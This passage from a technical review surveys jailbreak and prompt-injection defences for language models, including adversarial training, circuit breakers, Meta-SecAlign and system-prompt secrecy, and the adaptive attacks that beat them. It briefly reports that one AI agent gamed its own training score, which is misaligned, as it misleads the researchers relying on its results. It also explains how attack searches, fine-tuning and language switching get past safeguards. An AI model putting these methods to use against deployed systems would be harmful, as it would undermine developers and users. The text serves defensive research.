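δ* = the δ that maximises log P(h | e(x) + δ), with every δᵢ no longer than ε

Here e(x) is the list of embeddings for the request, and ε limits how far each one can move. The weights are then adjusted to minimise

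−α × E[log(P(r | e(x) + δ*) / P(h | e(x) + δ*))] + E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

With this method, Fu and Wang trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 13 to 17 minutes each.

It isn't obvious that this should help against text, because the altered embeddings generally match no token. Fu and Wang prove that it does in a much simpler setting, a linear version of the architecture that solves regression problems. There, a larger ε lowers an upper bound on the error that an attacker can cause by changing the input. The proof doesn't cover real language models, so their experiments are better evidence. They ran GCG on 100 requests, sent each resulting prompt five times and averaged the results. They measured usefulness by how often a model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model. All figures are in per cent:

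| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 series, 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Training made every model more resistant to GCG but also less useful. GCG's success rate on Mistral after training is one of the lowest, but Mistral also lost by far the most usefulness, so some of its apparent resistance may just be general damage. Fu and Wang's own variant, which adds a term that evens out the embedding table, restored Vicuna's usefulness to 65.1% with a GCG success rate of 16.4%, but it reduced the Llama 3 model's usefulness further, to 29.7%.

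Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, compared several kinds of training on Llama 3 8B. One of them, latent adversarial training, alters the activations in the model's inner layers instead of the embeddings. Another combines altered embeddings with GCG strings. The researchers attacked each model with GCG and four methods that don't use gradients. In the most effective of these, a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, writes prompts that would naturally come before a harmful answer. The last column gives the score on XSTest, which the researchers used to check whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. In per cent:

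| Training | GCG | Prompts from the diffusion model | At least one of five attacks | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Altered embeddings | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Altered activations | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Embeddings and GCG strings | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

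All the methods cut GCG's success rate by at least three quarters. But each method except the researchers' own was still vulnerable to at least one attack that worked on 77% or more of the requests. The comparison favours the researchers' method because it trains on prompts from the same kind of diffusion model that generated the test prompts. The circuit-breaker model also has an unfair advantage in the last column, because its training data included XSTest.

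Adversarial training hardly changed scores on knowledge tests, so its main drawback here was that models refused more harmless requests. It helped most against attacks that resemble those used in training. R2D2's weakness against TAP, an attack that keeps rewriting the request, is consistent with this.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make a defence that doesn't depend on the attack, so they trained the model's activations instead of its refusals. Let a be the original model's activation on a piece of harmful text and a′ the new model's activation on the same text, and let b and b′ be the corresponding activations on harmless text. The training minimises

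c₁ × max(0, cos(a, a′)) + c₂ × ‖b − b′‖

The first term pushes a′ towards a right angle to a, where the cosine is zero. The model can then no longer continue the harmful text in the usual way and tends to become incoherent. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text where they were. The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training to emphasize the second term more towards the end.

In the first results, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 44.5% to 2.5%, and prefilling's fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. On a Mistral model, GCG's fell from 88.7% to 11.2%. The models' scores on a conversation test barely changed. The R2D2 model scored markedly lower on that test than the Mistral model, although the two also differed in their earlier fine-tuning.

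Zou, Phan and colleagues also reported that the defence withstood attacks in embedding space, where the attacker may set the embeddings to any values, with success rates of 9.6% on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, improved the attack's optimiser and starting point, which raised the rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. When they also generated 20 replies per request during the attack and counted a success if any of them was harmful, both rates reached 100%. The extra tries account for much of the second increase, but the first increase shows that the original attack was too weak to test the defence.

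Schwinn and Geisler point out that an embedding attack is unrealistic against a closed model, because users can only send text. But text attacks have also beaten this defence, including the IRIS strings that Huang and colleagues optimised on the undefended version of the same Llama model.

### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers have used similar training against prompt injection. Meta-SecAlign is an open model, based on Llama 3, that keeps trusted instructions and untrusted material in separate roles. Its developers used preference training, which works with pairs of replies to the same input. The preferred reply, y⁺, follows the user's instruction, and the rejected one, y⁻, follows the injected instruction. A standard loss for such pairs is

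−log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x))])

where P₀ is the model before this training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts to each pair. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

This lowers the probability of obeying an injected instruction, just as refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer. The developers reported that attacks succeeded only 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. However, those attacks were fixed in advance and not adapted to the defence.

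### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Three of the defences rely on training: circuit breakers, Meta-SecAlign and StruQ. The last two defend against prompt injection. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and gave the attacker plenty of computing power.

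An attack using reinforcement learning succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests against circuit breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. In this attack, a language model proposes an attack prompt, receives the defended model's reply and a score, and revises the prompt up to five times. It does this in 32 separate sessions for each case, and the program adjusts the attacking model's weights to favour what worked. Against Meta-SecAlign, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo.

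These rates measure how often a determined attacker eventually succeeds, since one case could involve up to 160 tries with feedback after each. They aren't comparable to the rate for a single GCG suffix. But the researchers checked the successes by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain them. More than 500 people also entered a competition with 40 challenges, which tested several of the defences in simulated agent tasks, and together they beat every challenge.

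Nasr and colleagues ran GCG, a gradient attack, against only one defence, which adds an optimised protective text to the prompt and doesn't train the model. Their results therefore don't show how well a gradient attack would do against any of the three trained defences. GCG succeeded against the prompt-based defence 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless describe gradient attacks on language models as unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

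The study also leaves out R2D2 and embedding-space training, which create new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues say that in image recognition, only this kind of training has given meaningful protection, and only against the type of attack it included. The comparison by Hu and colleagues suggests the same limit applies to language models.

### Agents that improve the search

*Claudini* (2026) supplies the missing gradient attack on Meta-SecAlign. The researchers gave AI coding agents a library of 33 published attack methods, the results of each, and a program that tested new methods with a fixed amount of computation. An agent would read the results, write a new optimiser, test it and repeat, mostly without human help. The agents wrote only the algorithms that search for attack strings, not the strings themselves.

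In the main run, the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to make three small models (Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Gemma) produce ten random tokens. Random targets have no meaning that an optimiser could exploit, so it can only make progress by searching better. On new targets for Qwen2.5, the agent's best method reached a loss of 0.26, compared with 2.45 for the strongest published method after automated tuning.

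The researchers tested the new optimisers on Meta-SecAlign, which the agents had never worked on. They gave the model 50 harmless instructions and placed the optimised string in the untrusted material. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best methods from Opus 4.6 and another agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the two agents' methods succeeded 84% and 92% of the time.

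The attack only had to make the model output one harmless word instead of following the user's instruction. Its success shows that untrusted text can override the user, but getting one word is far easier than making an agent carry out a task with several steps. Nasr and colleagues' 96% result is stronger evidence of practical danger in that respect, though it didn't come from a gradient attack.

The 82% may matter more to defenders than the 100%, because published methods, once properly tuned, could already defeat this training in about four cases out of five. The agents' improvement also came mostly from combining and tuning existing ideas. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. The researchers found few new ideas, and most of those were ways to free a search that had got stuck.

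In a separate run, the agents' methods also outperformed published ones against an open safeguard model, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe. One of these agents began to game its training score, for example by trying many random starting points, but this didn't help on new requests. The researchers argue that nobody should believe a defence is robust until it has survived this kind of automated search. That seems reasonable, because the search takes little compute compared with training a model and tests a defence much harder than default GCG does.

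### The defenders' case

Defenders can reply that adversarial training is worthwhile even if it only slows attackers down. In tests on Qwen2.5 14B by Hu and colleagues, it cut the success rate of GCG with an ordinary budget from 92% to between 5% and 9%. An attacker who downloads a standard tool and runs it once will usually fail against such a model.

It is harder to say how much the training hinders a better attacker, because none of these studies measured how much more computation an attacker needs to reach the same success rate after the training than before it. *Claudini* allowed about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations for each string on the 70-billion-parameter model. That takes about 40 minutes at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for a recent data-centre GPU. The barrier is therefore low for this model and this very easy target.

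Attackers with a private copy of a model can also undo its safety training by fine-tuning it, so they don't need to find an adversarial string, however hard that is. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. They also designed a loss that keeps the probabilities of the first five reply tokens close to those of the original model. Fine-tuning with this loss held the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning. A company can require such a loss when customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but no one can require it of people who have downloaded the weights.

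The largest Gemma 3 model resisted short searches in the tests by Cakar and colleagues, but the *Claudini* results weaken the case that size protects a model. The researchers allowed ten times as much computation for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign as for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the search could run each model about as many times. The larger version was, if anything, easier to attack. Greater size may therefore increase the computation an attack needs, roughly in proportion to the computation needed to run the model, without making the attack any less likely to succeed. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models and one easy target, so it is weak evidence about harmful requests to a large model with strong refusal training.

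The argument from closed weights has better support. The *Claudini* researchers see limited potential for serious misuse because their methods need gradients, and the few transfer tests on newer closed models found very low success rates. But keeping the weights secret does not stop reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers, which need only the model's replies and some way to score them. These were the methods that broke the trained defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

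A company that runs a closed model can also supplement refusal by checking requests and replies with separate classifiers, monitoring the model's internal state for signs of harm, limiting how often a user may try, and closing accounts. Nasr and colleagues got past every classifier they tested, but they still consider classifiers useful in a limited role because these filters stop less skilled attackers. Rate limits and account closures could matter more against adaptive attacks, which need many tries and a score after each. An attacker who loses an account after a few suspicious messages can't send 160 of them to the real service, and would have to develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. None of the tests of trained defences included such limits, so the reported success rates probably overstate how often the same attacker would succeed against a well-monitored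 service.

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot enforce classifiers or usage limits on copies that other people run. Companies that host an open model can add both, but limiting the number of attempts does little against a string that an attacker has already optimized on a private copy.

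## What the results imply for keeping a system prompt secret

A developer can use thousands of examples to train a model to handle harmful requests before release, but can't train it on a system prompt that another company will write later. The model has to learn that the prompt is confidential from an instruction within it, and then rank that instruction above a user's request to repeat the text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports that Wallace and colleagues observed in 2024 that models often gave the system prompt's instructions and users' requests the same priority, and that training on conflicts between them made models more robust.

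Requests to extract a system prompt are also harder to recognise than requests for harmful content. A request for weapon instructions is harmful in any application, but a request to repeat or translate earlier text is a problem only if that text is secret. A model that refused all requests to repeat or translate text would be useless to someone who wanted a contract translated. Yang and colleagues, who surveyed leaks in commercial applications, tested DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, on queries meant to extract a system prompt. It flagged only 38.3% of them.

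About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts in the survey had an instruction to keep the prompt secret. This doesn't show that the instruction has no effect, because the prompts that didn't leak are still hidden and nobody can count how many of them included it.

### Rewording the prompt

A developer who rents a closed model can change little except the prompt. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, keep the original prompt and search for a protective text to add at the end. A language model proposes five versions, a program scores them, and the model sees the best versions so far before it proposes more. The search minimises

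L + λ × max(0, 0.9 − U)

where L is leakage, U is usefulness relative to the original prompt, and λ is a large penalty that applies when usefulness falls below 90%. Leakage is a smoothed maximum over 50 extraction queries:

L = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × R_a), summed over the queries a

R_a is the share of the prompt's words that reappear in the reply in the same order. If the prompt is "Answer briefly as a gardening teacher" and the reply contains only "a gardening teacher", R_a is 3/6, or 0.5. A large β makes the most successful query dominate the sum.

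Jawad and Brunel tested three closed models with queries the search had not used. A language model judged whether each reply contained a paraphrase of the system prompt. For 30 prompts typical of real applications and 59 queries, the average success rates were, in per cent:

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 59 | 27 |
| Fixed instruction not to reveal the prompt | 28 | 51 | 11 |
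| PSM | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The instruction alone helped, but much less than PSM. The choice of measure also matters. Without a defence, GPT-5-mini gave a nearly verbatim copy of its system prompt only 2% of the time, so a test that counted only such copies would have made it seem almost safe.

PSM did little measurable harm to the models' answers to ordinary questions. With PSM, their similarity to a set of reference answers was 99.7% to 114.8% of its earlier level. However, a similarity score can stay high even if the model stops following a rule, such as a price limit.

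The success rates are averages over queries, but an attacker can send every query. If each query had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 59 would succeed about 95% of the time. Queries that fail on the same prompt probably fail for similar reasons, so the true figure should be lower, but the paper doesn't report it. Jawad and Brunel also didn't test a gradient attack.

### A learned soft prompt

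A platform that runs the model itself can add input that no user could type. AREA, the defence by Yang and colleagues, places a soft prompt of eight optimised embeddings after the secrecy instruction and leaves the weights unchanged. It is based on a measurement of attention in Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct:

share = A_def / (A_def + A_query)

Here A_def is the reply's average attention to the tokens of the secrecy instruction, and A_query is its average attention to the user's query. The share tended to be lower when the prompt leaked than when the model refused, even at the first token of the reply. This resembles the hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues found in jailbreaks, but it is only a correlation.

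The soft prompt minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- −log(A_def / A_query) on ordinary queries, which draws attention to the instruction
- −log P(refusal | extraction query), which makes a set refusal phrase likely
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the defence on ordinary queries, which preserves its usual behaviour

Leakage rose when the researchers dropped either of the first two terms, so the attention term seems to add something to the trained refusal. The results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4.1 scoring everything from 1 to 10, were:

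| Defence | Leakage | Quality of replies | Consistency with undefended replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the text of the system prompt with learned numbers. That leaves little text to copy, but the model follows the developer's instructions less well. AREA cut leakage from 4.73 to 1.57 and from 5.76 to 2.06 on two of the three models, and the quality of replies fell by less than one point on all three.

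An average leakage of 1.40 could mean faint hints in many replies, or complete disclosure in about 4% of them and none in the rest. The platform also has to train a new soft prompt for every system prompt, which takes about nine minutes on an H200, a data-centre GPU.

### Detection from the model's own probabilities

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, try to recognise an attack before the model replies. Their detector, LeakGauge, adds a short sentence z after the user's query, in which the model announces that it will give its system prompt. The program doesn't ask the model to write this sentence. It only reads how probable the model finds each token:

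v = (log P(z₁ | x), log P(z₂ | x, z₁), …, log P(z_T | x, z₁, …, z_T₋₁))

LeakGauge uses a neural network with fewer than 500 parameters to turn a list of log-probabilities into a risk score. An attacker adds up the same kind of log-probabilities in the token-forcing loss to measure progress, so LeakGauge can use them to warn of a leak.

The researchers tested LeakGauge on 11 open models with 8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. With system prompts and attacks it had not seen in training, it scored a random attack higher than a random ordinary query 94.4% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it caught 96.3% of the attacks in a separate collection at a threshold that also flagged 5% of ordinary queries. It added about 10 milliseconds per request.

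These figures measure how well the detector catches attempts, whether or not the prompt would have leaked. Its false alarms make the system less useful. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 queries the detector would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 5,000 ordinary queries, so 98% of its alarms would be false. A company could respond to an alarm with a further check instead of a refusal, but an alarm alone would be too weak a reason to close an account.

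Document editing is a harder case. Zhang and colleagues wrote 550 harmless requests that resemble extraction, such as asking the model to split a pasted email into numbered paragraphs without changing its wording. The standard version of LeakGauge flagged 5.6% of these on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 22.2% on GLM-5.2, a much larger model. A version that worded the added sentence differently flagged 8.9% and 9.6%, respectively.

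### How demanding the GCG tests were

AREA and LeakGauge were both tested against GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each test, the attacker had the model's weights and optimised 20 tokens to add to an existing extraction query.

The attacker in the AREA test knew the secrecy instruction and the method for making the soft prompt, but not the hidden system prompt, so the attacker optimised on a sample prompt. Yang and colleagues used GCG's default configuration and don't state the number of steps. Compared with no defence, AREA reduced the leakage score from 8.02 to 2.39 and the similarity in meaning between the reply and the system prompt from 0.76 to 0.27, where 1 means identical. Ordinary extraction queries against AREA had scored 1.40 for leakage and 0.13 for similarity, so GCG made the attack stronger but did not defeat the defence.

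Zhang and colleagues ran 300 iterations and counted a success when the reply reproduced at least half of the system prompt. Their search apparently used the hidden prompt itself as the target, which no real attacker could do. They varied what the attacker knew about the detector, and in some tests used two detectors that differed in the wording of the added sentence. The success rates, in per cent:

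| Detectors in use | Detectors the attacker knew | Leaked before filtering | Leaked and not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 46.9 | 10.2 |
| One | One | 29.9 | 27.5 |
| Two | One | 29.9 | 0.7 |
| Two | Both | 24.0 | 5.9 |

A single detector stopped only 8% of the successful leaks when the attacker knew about it. Adding a second detector restored most of the protection, especially when the attacker didn't know about the second one. A company that relies on this defense has to keep the detectors' wording secret too, but users never see that text in a reply, and the company can change it without rewriting the application.

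One optimiser limited to 300 iterations is a weak test of either defence. Even without a detector, the search by Zhang and colleagues recovered half of the text in fewer than half of the cases. When Nayan and colleagues reran PLeak on an undefended Llama 3.2 model, it recovered 92% of prompts exactly. The models and prompts differ, but the gap suggests that the search was weak even without a defence. The task was harder when the attacker took detectors into account, but the iteration limit stayed the same, so some of the drop from 46.9% to 24.0% may only reflect a search that stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues say that the test doesn't establish robustness against an attacker who can keep adapting.

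The AREA test had a similar weakness because the attacker optimised on a single sample prompt. PLeak recovered far more prompts with eight samples than with two.

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that GCG was not the most dangerous attack on AREA. A language model rewrote extraction queries over up to 500 attempts, and the researchers used the true prompt to select the most revealing replies. Similarity to the prompt reached about 0.67, compared with 0.27 for GCG. A real attacker couldn't select replies this way, and most of the leaked text was paraphrase. When the attacker had only the visible replies, leakage rose slightly. Still, a defender who tested only with GCG would have missed this weakness, much as earlier tests of trained defences missed attacks that adaptive evaluation later found.

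### Whether an attacker needs gradients

Serpa and colleagues tested how many models would reveal a secret in conversation. They put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get each model to reveal the code. The agent could only send messages and read replies, and a program hid the code from it so that it couldn't give itself the answer.

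Of 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, 296 (82%) revealed the code. Another 50 had not done so when the count ended, and the researchers discarded the other 17. Four models released later also revealed it. More than half of the 300 successes involved switching to a language other than English, most often French.

A model counted as captured after a single success, and copying 16 characters is much easier than copying a system prompt of several hundred words. The catalogue also includes many niche models, including some tuned for role-play, so 82% is not an estimate for the leading models. Serpa and colleagues say that a capture shows only that the model gave a user's request priority over its system instruction at least once. The 50 models that were not captured may just not have been given a request that would have worked.

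Surveys of real applications also found widespread prompt leaks. Yang and colleagues extracted prompts from 89% of the applications they tested, using queries from public collections, and Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable. Someone who wants one application's prompt therefore has little reason to rent a GPU and run a gradient search. The search is more useful to an attacker who wants one string that works on many applications, or to a defender looking for weaknesses that handwritten queries miss. None of these studies tried optimised strings on the models that had resisted conversational attacks, where gradients might make a real difference.

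### What belongs in a system prompt

OWASP's advice to keep credentials out of the system prompt, and not to treat the prompt as a secret, is consistent with these results. The guidance, as Serpa and colleagues quote it, also warns against using the prompt as a security control. For example, if an assistant may refund at most $50, ordinary software should enforce the limit, because a user might get the model to ignore a limit written in its prompt.

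Of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues examined, about 1.6%, or roughly 17, exposed credentials or similar access details, and 2.9% exposed personal information about the developer, in some cases a home address. One popular travel planner had its key for a map service in the prompt, and its developer cancelled the key after the researchers reported the leak. The developers could have left these details out of the prompt, since the model didn't need the key or the address to do its job.

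The advice doesn't protect the application's working instructions, which the model needs and which every leaked prompt contained. Jawad and Brunel describe such instructions as the core intellectual property of many products and point to marketplaces where people buy and sell prompts. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks on their platforms as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

How much this secrecy is worth depends on the product. A rival can partly reconstruct instructions from an application's ordinary answers, and no defence against copying will stop this. Public collections on GitHub already hold extracted prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products. Some developers, including some on Poe, make their prompts public. A company can do this without much risk if its models, data and software are hard to copy. A small application that consists of little more than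 a prompt and a rented model has more to lose, so a lightweight defence such as PSM may be worthwhile if it deters casual copying. Such a defence is still not a good reason to put a password back into the prompt.
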